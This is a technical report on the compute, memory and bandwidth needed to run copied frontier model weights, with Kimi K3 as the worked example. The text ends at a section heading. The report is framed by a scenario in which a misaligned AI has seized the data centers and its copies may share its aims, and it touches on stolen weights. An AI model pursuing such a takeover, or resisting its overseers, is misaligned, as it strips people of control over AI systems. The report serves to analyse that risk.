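# Running copied AI models without large data centers: inference compute compared with training compute

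## What a copied model is and what running it involves

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. How well it does this depends almost entirely on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer produces by training and stores as ordinary files. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a very large data center. Running the finished model takes far less hardware, and anyone with the files and a suitable machine can do it.

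That difference could matter a great deal if a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, took control of the data centers. Suppose some people, the holders, still had a copy of a frontier model's weights and whatever other computers they could find. Would the model work for them without the data centers that trained it?

To narrow this to a question about hardware, we assume that the copied files are complete and that the holders have software that runs the model. The first assumption is generous, because developers have every reason to guard the weights, which RAND describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The second matters because a bare weight file is a long series of blocks of numbers, and running the model requires knowing what to multiply by what, and in which order. A reply to the forum question *How useful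 could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests that the file shows quite a bit about the architecture, including the size of each block and probably its name. This problem doesn't arise for a model whose developer has published everything, such as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the main example in the calculations that follow.

Assuming that the model cooperates is the most generous assumption. A copy of the model that seized the data centers would have identical weights and quite possibly the same aims. The holders might instead have an older model or another company's, but they would still need some reason to trust it. This is a serious problem that better hardware does not solve.

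### Weights and training

A model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of pieces of text, these small shifts add up to a model that can write code or explain chemistry. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

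After training, answering questions does not change the weights, so a copy of the files is the same model as the original and doesn't wear out with use. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the training text or the training machines. The files are also easy to move, because even a model with one trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the memory maker SK hynix, calculates that Kimi K2.5, a model of that size, takes up 562.5 GB in a compact number format.

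### What happens when the model answers

A portable drive can store a model but can't run it. To run a model, software first splits the input into tokens, units of text on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It converts each token into a list of numbers, which then pass through the model's layers in order (Kimi K3 has 93). Each layer combines the numbers with its own weights. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely tokens as the next piece of the answer.

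Running the model has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the input. The chip can handle the input tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start, and the time this takes determines how long the user waits for the first token of the answer, as ACM Queue explains. In decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer of 1,000 tokens ordinarily takes about 1,000 passes through the model. Many recent models also write long reasoning before they answer, and every token of that reasoning needs its own pass.

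Each new token also depends on everything that came before it. To avoid recomputing all the earlier text at every pass, the software keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache. The cache saves arithmetic but uses memory. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, it grows by about 500 KB per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). An input of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would need about 50 GB of cache on top of the weights. Many newer models have designs that use less memory per token, but the cache still grows as the text gets longer.

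One set of loaded weights can serve many streams of work at once. Each stream is a running copy of the model, with its own text and cache, so a thousand copies may be running from only a few sets of weights in memory.

### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

Engineers measure arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second, which for the best AI chips is in the quadrillions. Prefill uses this capacity well because the chip applies each weight it reads to every token of the input.

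Memory here means the fast working memory that holds the weights and the cache while the model runs. If the model doesn't fit, whoever is running it has to shrink it, split it across several machines, or keep part of it in slower memory or storage.

Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, is usually the most important of these quantities for decode. To write one token for one copy, the chip reads the weights it needs from memory, uses each of them once, and then reads weights again for the next token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research center imec, recommends keeping in mind the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads. This ratio is high in prefill and very low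 in decode.

In an example from Ha and colleagues, a chip reads a 36 GB stack of memory at 1 TB/s. Reading all of it takes 0.036 seconds, so if every token requires one full read, the model can generate at most 27.8 tokens per second. With 576 GB of memory at the same 1 TB/s, a full read takes 0.576 seconds and the limit drops to 1.7 tokens per second. Because memory reads set these limits, a chip with faster arithmetic would not raise them.

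Kimi K2.5 takes up roughly 576 GB, so one modest machine would struggle to run it if it had to read all the weights for every token. A design called mixture of experts, which most frontier models now use, partly solves this problem. Most layers of such a model contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters in total but only 32 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any single token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic per token and, for one copy, cuts the reading to about 3% of the weights. It doesn't reduce the storage needed, because the next token may call for different experts and the whole trillion parameters must therefore stay within quick reach.

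### Four kinds of hardware

The graphics card is the most important part of a gaming PC for running a model. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top consumer card of 2025, has 32 GB of memory and reads it at about 1.8 TB/s. Most gamers own cards with 8 to 16 GB. The PC also has ordinary memory, typically 16 to 64 GB, but it has only roughly a twentieth of the RTX 5090's bandwidth.

A large-memory workstation has much more room. The Mac Studio that Apple (2026) announced in August comes with up to 512 GB of memory at 1.2 TB/s. Apple planned to ship the 512 GB version in late October, and its price was likely to start well above $10,000, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026). Ha and colleagues list a cheaper machine, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, with 128 GB at 273 GB/s, for $4,699. They leave the DGX Station, which has 748 GB, out of their comparison because it starts at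 around $80,000, more than they think an individual could easily pay.

AI data centers use eight-accelerator servers as a standard unit. An accelerator is a chip made for this kind of arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA's manual for the DGX B300 lists eight chips with 288 GB of memory each, 2.3 TB in all, and a peak of 72 quadrillion FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists the total memory as 2.1 TB and the bandwidth as 64 TB/s. The newer server in NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* has the same 2.3 TB but reads it at 160 TB/s.

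A DGX B300 weighs up to 168 kg and draws 14.5 kW, about as much as a dozen American homes use on average. It needs a 200–240 volt supply and intake air between 10 and 30 °C. These requirements would be hard to meet in a spare bedroom, but a workshop with heavy wiring and good ventilation could probably meet them. It is by far the most powerful machine that a small group could plausibly obtain and run.

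| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Full reads of memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC (one RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 56 |
| Workstation (Mac Studio, M5 Ultra) | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | 2.3 |
| Eight-accelerator server (DGX B300) | 2.3 TB | 64 TB/s | 28 |

The last column is bandwidth divided by memory. It gives the highest speed, in tokens per second, at which one copy could write if the model filled the machine's memory and used every weight for every token. The gaming PC has the highest figure only because it has so little memory. The Mac has sixteen times as much memory and reads it more slowly, so it depends heavily on mixture of experts to run a model that fills it at a useful speed. Only the server has both a lot of memory and enough bandwidth to read it quickly.

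A large data center, which the AI has in this scenario, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW for computing hardware in November 2026. That is enough to run about 70,000 DGX B300 servers, and more than the roughly 800 MW that San Diego draws on average. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and similar sources, and expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

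Researchers often compare data centers in H100-equivalents, because power is a poor way to compare sites with different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022. As of late May 2026, the largest site by this measure was Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

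### Useful speed and useful scale

A machine can run a frontier model but produce only one word a minute, which is too slow for almost everyone. Two tests are more informative than whether the machine can run the model at all.

Useful speed is measured here as the number of tokens per second that a single running copy writes. Ha and colleagues take 50 as the mark of smooth interactive use, which is close to what paying customers get. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot's own service delivered the model's output at 62 tokens per second in July 2026. Fifty tokens per second is more than 2,000 words a minute, much faster than people read, but a good part of the output may be reasoning that the user doesn't read and still has to wait for. A copy that works on a problem overnight, with nobody waiting at the screen, could be worth having at a small fraction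 of that speed.

The total output of a copied model is the number of copies its holders can run, times the speed of each copy, times the hours they run. Ten copies writing 50 tokens per second each produce 43.2 million tokens in a day, while one copy writing 5 tokens per second produces 432,000. Running time matters as much as the number of copies, because output stops when a server loses electricity.

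Separate copies of a model can work on separate problems with little contact, so a second server in another city can double the number of copies. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that, in general, running a model spreads across sites much more easily than training one does. It also points out that someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model. If models come to depend on heavy computation at the time of use, running costs would make up most of the total for anyone who wants to operate on the scale of today's leading services.

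A machine can run a model fast enough but handle only a few tasks at once. In a simulation by Ha and colleagues, a DGX Spark could run fewer than ten simultaneous tasks at 50 tokens per second each, and in some configurations it could not run even one at that speed. Fewer than ten might be enough for a household, but the AI in this scenario has the chips that trained the model. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it.

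## The computing used in training compared with the computing used in running

The computing used to train a model is easy to compare with the computing used to run it, because both depend on the operations a chip performs with each weight for each token. The ratio between them depends almost entirely on the number of tokens in the training data.

### Counting the operations

To write one token, a chip multiplies each weight that the token uses by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP to write a token, and the same amount to read a token of input.

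Training on a token begins with the same forward pass through the layers, which takes 2N FLOP. The software then works backward from the last layer to find how each weight contributed to the error in the prediction. At every layer it calculates how the error changes with the layer's weights, which it uses to adjust them, and how the error changes with the layer's inputs, which it uses to continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOP. The total is 6N FLOP per training token, or 6ND for D tokens.

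Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the institute fills in its database of models, gives this formula for models whose developers have not reported the training compute. For a mixture-of-experts model, N covers only the active experts.

Dividing the training compute, 6ND, by the compute needed to generate one token, 2N, gives 3D, which does not depend on the size of the model. Training a model therefore takes as much arithmetic as using the finished model to generate three times as many tokens as its training data contained.

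Moonshot AI published the two numbers needed to estimate the training compute of Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025, a year before Kimi K3. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report, gives about 32 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Six times 32 billion times 15.5 trillion is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing one token takes 64 billion FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as writing about 46 trillion tokens. A single copy writing 50 tokens per second would need more than 29,000 years to produce that much text.

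Both rules count only arithmetic on the weights. They leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. According to the K2 report, doubling the number of attention units would have raised the arithmetic of inference by 83% for a text of 128,000 tokens. Attention therefore already made up about five sixths of the work at that length, and a token there takes nearly six times the arithmetic that the 2N rule gives. Moonshot did most of the training on stretches of only 4,096 tokens, where the effect is small. The computing used to train K2 would therefore let copies working on very long documents process closer to 8 trillion tokens than 46 trillion.

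The other omission has the opposite effect. The figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP covers pre-training but not the later training in following instructions and solving problems. In late 2025, the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described the cost of that later stage as becoming comparable to that of pre-training at the leading companies. For recent models, 3D could be too low by roughly a factor of two.

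### Why running costs grow more slowly than training costs

A bigger training run usually produces a bigger model, which needs more compute to generate each token. For a developer who wants the best model possible from a fixed training budget, the compute per token rises only with the square root of the training compute. The standard estimate is that such a developer uses about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into 6ND gives a training compute C of 120N², so N is √(C/120) and the compute per token, 2N, is about 0.18√C. Multiplying the training compute by 100 therefore multiplies both the parameters and the training tokens by 10. Each token then takes ten times as much compute to generate, and the training compute could generate ten times as many tokens as before.

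Kimi K2 does not fit this rule well because Moonshot trained it on about 480 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. With C at 3 × 10^24, the rule predicts about 158 billion active parameters and 320 billion FLOP per token, five times the real figure.

Part of the explanation is mixture of experts, which gets more out of each active parameter. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments, a model that used one expert in 8 needed 1.69 times as much training compute as a model that used one in 48 to predict text equally accurately. The rest of the explanation is probably that a company with many customers can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because it pays for training once and for inference every day. Anyone who copies the weights also gets a model that is cheaper to run, without having paid for the extra training. The square-root rule is therefore a decent guide to how costs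 grow from one generation of models to the next, but it doesn't predict well what a particular model costs to run.

### The largest training runs

K2's training run was small by the standards of the biggest companies. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as K2. Such estimates are rough, since Epoch allows for an error of a factor of three even in those it labels "confident".

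The record for training compute is probably higher than Grok 4's by now, since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. However, Epoch's analyst Josh You estimated in the Transformer article that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and he didn't expect one before 2027.

That forecast looks cautious given what companies have built since. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and Epoch puts typical utilization, the fraction of that peak achieved in a large training run, at 30–50%. At 40%, Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, could do 10^27 FLOP in less than six weeks. That doesn't mean Meta or anyone else has used a site that way, because a training run competes with a developer's other uses for its chips.

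### What developers use their computing for

The run that produces a model's weights accounts for a fairly small part of a company's spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to the final training of models it released. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, both of which had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released.

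Denain and Wu measured spending in dollars, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does, so the final run's share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than its share of the spending.

Developers also need computing to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was about half research and development and half inference, with a larger share going to research the year before. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate spending of $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and an implied $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Combining the OpenAI figures, which come from different years, suggests that only about 5% of a leading developer's computing goes into final training runs.

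Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which by the 3D rule takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion. A year of inference therefore used about as much compute as one training run.

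Epoch argues that developers have reason to divide computing about evenly between training and inference, because they can trade one for the other. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets it get the same results from a tenth of the inference, it can use 10 units for each and cut the total from 101 to 20. When increasing training reduces inference by the same factor, the total is smallest with an even split. The argument assumes that this trade is possible over a wide enough range and that developers predict demand reasonably well.

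People with copied weights have no such balance to strike, and every FLOP they can find goes into running the model.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

When a training run ends, its chips are free to run the new model. If they worked as efficiently as they did in training, then in the time the training took they could generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This is why a developer can go from no copies of a new model to an enormous number very quickly.

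Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. About 2,000 of these chips, running at 30% of that peak, would have finished training in two months. The cluster size is an assumption, chosen to give a plausible training time. Writing 46 trillion tokens in two months requires about 9 million tokens per second, the combined output of 180,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each.

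In practice the number would be lower, because chips reach a smaller share of their peak arithmetic speed when generating text than when training a model. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, because so much of it is inference. If the chips did a third as much useful work per second, they could still run about 60,000 copies.

By the same calculation, the largest clusters could run millions of copies. A cluster that can do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days averages 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI, so it needs about 208 billion FLOP per token. The cluster could therefore run about 5.5 million copies of K3 at 50 tokens per second, or nearly 2 million if it ran a third as efficiently.

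Dario Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies is therefore reasonable if data centers keep growing as planned and the whole training cluster switches to inference. He includes the estimate in his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and says that it matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He also describes the copies as working at 10 to 100 times human speed. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so 50 tokens per second is about fifteen times as fast as speech, near the bottom of that range. At a hundred times the speed of speech, the same chips would run only about a seventh as many copies. Even fewer tasks could run at once if they needed long reasoning or several attempts.

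Epoch AI calls the same property "train once, deploy many". Its example is a frontier model that takes tens of thousands of GPUs to train but only a few dozen per instance to run, so the training GPUs could run roughly a thousand instances. An instance here is one loaded set of weights, which can serve hundreds of running copies at once, so this figure is not directly comparable with Amodei's millions of copies.

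Epoch's main argument is economic. It models a developer's output as I × T^c, where I is the compute used for inference, T is the compute used for training, and c measures how much inference a better-trained model saves. Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though this is very uncertain. If so, a developer that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies of a model trained with twice the compute, which raises its output about fourfold.

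The formula assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, which is true of answering customers' questions but doubtful for a single research project. It also assumes that training and inference compute can substitute for each other, which Epoch expects to hold over a few orders of magnitude at most. Still, the formula describes the holders' disadvantage well. For them, T is fixed at the training compute the developer had used before they copied the files. Doubling their hardware doubles their output, while an AI that controls the data centers can increase both training and inference compute.

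### Memory for training

Training also needs much more memory than running, and a lack of memory would stop most small groups before a lack of computing power did. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, set up further training of K3 that can change every weight.

Running a model requires storing only its weights and its cache. Training also requires storing a gradient for each weight, a number that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Adam, the usual method of applying these changes, keeps two running averages of past gradients for every weight so that one unusual batch of text doesn't change the model too much. It also keeps a more precise master copy of the weights, because many of the changes are so small that they would be lost to rounding in a 16-bit number. Engineers call the averages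 and the master copy the optimizer state.

| What Applied Compute stores | Bytes per parameter | Total for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 5.6 TB |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| Two running averages (16-bit each) | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| Gradients (32-bit) | 4 | 11.2 TB |
| Total | 14 | 39.2 TB |

Running K3 takes about 1.56 TB of memory, because nearly all its weights work well in a 4-bit format. That fits on a single DGX B300, although Feng and Bertoncini use two to get good speed. Training takes 25 times as much memory. They reduced this to about 10 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB, by moving the gradients to ordinary memory in small pieces and using each piece immediately, so a full set never exists at once. Even then, saving the training state to disk would take 75 to 90 minutes at the speeds they saw on shared storage.

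These totals leave out the intermediate results of each layer, which the software has to keep until the backward pass reaches that layer. When the model is only running, the chip can discard most of them as soon as the next layer has used them. Feng and Bertoncini found that with about 100,000 tokens on each chip, one step in the standard code took up more than 100 GB of a B300's roughly 270 GB of memory. Rewriting that step saved about 90 GB per chip. An experienced team can find savings like that, but a group that has only just obtained a server might spend weeks on them.

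### Why training needs fast connections

Moonshot spread K2's working weights and gradients, about 6 TB, over groups of 256 GPUs. Training updated the weights once every 67 million tokens, or about 230,000 times in total. At each update, all the groups had to combine their gradients before any could continue. Each of Moonshot's servers had eight network links of 400 gigabits per second for this kind of traffic.

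An ordinary internet connection would be far too slow for training in this way. One full set of K2's gradients at 32 bits each is about 4.2 TB. Sending it takes around 10 seconds over the links of one of Moonshot's servers and more than nine hours over a gigabit home connection. Sending gradients for 230,000 updates would take about 240 years over the home connection. Training methods that exchange updates much less often shorten this time enormously, but Transformer notes that even companies that connect their own data centers lose efficiency.

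Separate running copies don't have this problem, since they have no gradients to exchange.

### Light fine-tuning

The holders could still change the model a little through light fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, often less than 1% of the total. The frozen weights need no gradients, running averages or master copy, so the 14 bytes per parameter apply only to the extra weights.

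For K3, additions equal to 0.1% of the model would be 2.8 billion parameters and take about 39 GB. At 1%, they would take about 390 GB. With the 1.56 TB of frozen weights, the total would be between 1.6 and 1.95 TB, which in principle fits in the 2.1 to 2.3 TB of a DGX B300. The smaller version would leave room for the intermediate results, but the larger one would be very tight. These figures are calculated from the memory list, and Feng and Bertoncini did not test this setup.

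The amount of computation is not an obstacle. The software can skip computing the gradients of the frozen weights, so each token takes about 4N FLOP instead of 6N. Training on 100 million tokens of new text takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a DGX B300 could do in under two hours even at a tenth of its peak speed.

By training the model on a hundred million tokens, the holders could probably adapt it to their own tools or to a specialized subject, and perhaps undo some habits they disliked. But that is less than a hundred-thousandth of what K2 trained on, so the model would be unlikely to become much more intelligent overall.

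Retraining all of K3's weights, as Applied Compute does, takes the 28 TB of memory described above. Twelve DGX B300s have that much GPU memory, although the company keeps most of the data in the servers' ordinary memory. It reports completing 50 steps of training on a difficult coding task within a day. A well-equipped group of holders might manage something similar, but they would still be improving a model that someone else had made.

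### Training a successor

Holders of a copied model could not realistically train the next frontier model. A single DGX B300 server running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed would need about 550 years to perform as much computation as the training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model. A hundred of these servers, drawing about 1.5 MW, would need five and a half years, and Grok 4 would be outdated by then.

A hundred servers with fast connections could train something like Kimi K2 in a month or two, allowing for the slower 16-bit arithmetic that Moonshot used. But a small group that already has a better model would have little reason to do so.

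The holders of copied weights would also lack much of what a training run needs besides chips. The weight files contain neither the training text nor the results of the experiments that took up most of the developer's research budget. Denain and Wu suggest that a company some way behind the frontier can skip many of those experiments by learning from the leaders. MiniMax's spending fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Learning from the leaders also only helps a company catch up, and a successor would have to go further than anything the holders could copy.

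Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Lee expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

The holders could partly make up for an older model by letting it work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the AI trained a model with ten times the compute of theirs, the holders would need about 25 times as much inference compute per task to keep up. The paper also finds that the gains level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference compute, so on some tasks no amount would be enough.

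## How memory, bandwidth and shared use set the speed and cost of a copy

The holders of a copied model can't improve it much, so its value to them depends on how much work it can do on their machines. Memory bandwidth largely sets the speed of a single copy. The cost of running that copy depends mainly on how many other copies share each read of the weights from memory.

### Kimi K3 and the closed frontier

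Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights later that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Every layer after the first contains 896 experts, and the selector picks 16 of them for each token. The files take up about 1.56 TB.

At release, K3 was slightly behind the best closed models. Moonshot AI wrote that K3's overall performance trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the results it published with the weights, K3 is rated 1,686 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, against 1,747 for Fable 5 and 1,736 for Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, K3 got 43.5% right without tools, compared with 53.3% for Fable 5 and 44.5% for Sol.

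K3 beat both on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks. However, Fable 5 handed 35% of those tasks to a weaker Anthropic model because of its usage policy, so K3's lead over Fable 5 probably overstates how much better it is. The WebDev Arena, a blind ranking of coding models, is a more independent sign of quality. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 reached the top of that ranking within hours of launch, ahead of every closed model.

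Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so K3 is probably several months behind. It is still the best available stand-in for a copied frontier model because neither company publishes the size of its models.

### What a token uses

As with Kimi K2.5, K3's total parameters determine how much memory a machine needs, because the next token may require any of the experts. Its active parameters determine the amount of computation per token. Featherless, a company that sells access to open models, points out that if a required expert is on a disk, generation has to pause until it is loaded.

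The memory requirement is strict. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a small provider's account of its first week with the model, lists 1,536 GB of memory for a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. That is about 24 GB too little for K3's weights, so Umans needed two such servers to run a single copy. K3 barely fits on one DGX B300, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models.

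The experts take up about 1.45 TB of the model's 1.56 TB, based on the configuration file that Moonshot AI released. Each expert consists of three 3,584 by 3,072 grids of weights, for a total of 33 million weights. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts have 2.72 trillion weights, about 97% of the model. Moonshot stores them in a 4-bit format with a small scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

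A single token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers, which total 48.6 billion weights, or 26 GB. The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that every token uses, such as the attention layers and two "shared" experts per layer. Moonshot kept these at 16 bits, so they take up about 111 GB. Adding 111 GB to 1.45 TB gives 1.56 TB, which matches the size of the files.

Generating one token therefore requires reading about 137 GB of weights, and four fifths of that is outside the experts that the selector chooses from. K3's sparse design uses so few of these experts per token that, with one user, reading the rest of the model takes most of the time.

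### The speed of a single copy

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the time a chip takes to write a token. The chip has to read the weights and do the arithmetic, and it can do both at once, so the time is whichever of the two is longer:

time per token = max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, 2 × active parameters × batch ÷ FLOP/s)

The batch is the number of tokens, normally one from each running copy, that the chip processes in one pass through the model. With a single user, the batch is 1, and the first term, the time spent reading from memory, is almost always the longer one. On a DGX B300, reading 137 GB at 64 TB/s takes about 2.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 208 billion FLOP, takes about 3 microseconds at the server's peak speed, or roughly 1/700 as long.

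The formula also applies to a server without AI chips, as long as it has enough ordinary memory. Featherless uses a bandwidth of 576 GB/s, about what twelve channels of fast DDR5 memory provide. K3 needs 137 GB of weights per token, so its ceiling at that bandwidth is 4.2 tokens per second. Featherless's figures give a ceiling of about 11 because it assumes that all 104 billion active parameters are stored at 4 bits, which would require only 52 GB per token. More than half of them are stored at 16 bits. The holders could make up some of the difference by compressing the 16-bit weights, at some risk to the model's accuracy.

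At 2.1 milliseconds per token, a DGX B300 would generate about 470 tokens per second. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second for one user on eight GB300s, a closely related chip. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports 113. A real server therefore reaches only about a quarter of the speed its memory bandwidth would allow.

The difference comes mostly from dividing the model among eight chips. At each layer, every chip computes part of the result, and all eight have to combine their parts before any can go on. Erdil's formula for estimating this delay, based on NVIDIA's software, gives about 15 microseconds per exchange for eight chips in one H100 server, however little data they send. Two exchanges in each of K3's 93 layers would take 2.8 milliseconds, which is longer than reading the weights. Erdil concludes that at scale these delays limit speed more than memory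 bandwidth does, contrary to what people tend to learn from running models on a single card at home.

vLLM's measurements fit this explanation. With 16 chips instead of 8, a lone user got 118 tokens per second instead of 111. Twice the hardware and twice the bandwidth made K3 only 6% faster, because the extra chips also had to talk to each other.

Software quality matters about as much. K3 generated 44 tokens per second when LMSYS first got it running. Over fifteen rounds of changes, the developers raised that to 113 on the same kind of hardware by merging hundreds of tiny steps into larger ones and, most importantly, speeding up the exchanges between chips. The holders would get these improvements for free with K3, since the software is public. With weights copied from a closed developer, they might have to do the work themselves, and until they did, their model could run at less than half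 its possible speed.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding also speeds up generation for a single user. A much smaller draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one, so output quality doesn't change. With a draft model that proposes seven tokens at a time, vLLM's speed for one user rose from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight chips. K3 produced an average of 4.7 tokens per pass on code and 2.6 on creative writing, which is harder to guess.

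The draft model works so well on a big server because each pass spends most of its time on exchanges and other delays, so checking extra tokens adds little time. The gain would be smaller on ordinary server memory, because different tokens need different experts. If the selector chose experts at random, checking eight tokens at once would need about 120 experts per layer instead of 16, and each pass would read about 305 GB instead of 137. At 576 GB/s, the ceiling would be 5 tokens per second on ordinary chat and 9 on code, compared with 4.2 without the draft model. The chat figure uses LMSYS's finding that K3 kept about 2.7 tokens per pass. The figures for chat and code ignore the time the draft model takes to run.

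A draft model can even reduce a busy server's total output. When Umans tested one with eight simultaneous tasks on 16 B200s, total output fell by 27% because K3 was checking eight tokens for every 1.2 it kept. The draft model also took up memory that the server needed for long texts. LMSYS reduced the waste by checking only the guesses likely to be right, which made a server with 256 simultaneous chats 68% faster than one that checked every guess.

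### Memory for long inputs

In most models, every layer has a KV cache that grows with the text, but only 24 of K3's 93 layers do. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token.

The model's dimensions determine the size of both parts. In each of 24 layers, K3 stores 576 numbers of 2 bytes per token, or 1,152 bytes, for a total of about 27 KB per token. The fixed summary is a 128 by 128 grid for each of 96 attention heads in 69 layers. At 4 bytes per number, it takes up about 434 MB regardless of the text's length. LMSYS reports this as 54 MB on each of eight chips.

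| Length of text | Growing cache | Fixed summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.03 GB | 0.43 GB | 0.46 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 2.8 GB | 0.43 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 28 GB | 0.43 GB | 28 GB |

At 100,000 tokens, K3 needs about a sixteenth as much cache memory as Llama 3.1 405B. According to SGLang's guide to K3's architecture, K3 would need about 105 GB for a million tokens if all 93 layers had a cache that grows with context length.

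The chip has to read the cache as well as the weights for every new token. At 100,000 tokens, the cache adds about 2% to the 137 GB. At a million tokens it adds about 20%, which would slow the copy on ordinary server memory from 4.2 to about 3.5 tokens per second. So for one user, a long context slows K3 only a little once the model has read the text.

Processing a long text for the first time takes much longer than answering a follow-up question about it. On two B200 servers, Umans gave K3 a prompt of just over a million tokens and waited 151 seconds for the first token. A follow-up question took 2 seconds because the server had saved the results of processing the prompt. Holders with weaker machines would have good reason to save these results for any document they expected to use again.

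### Sharing each reading among many copies

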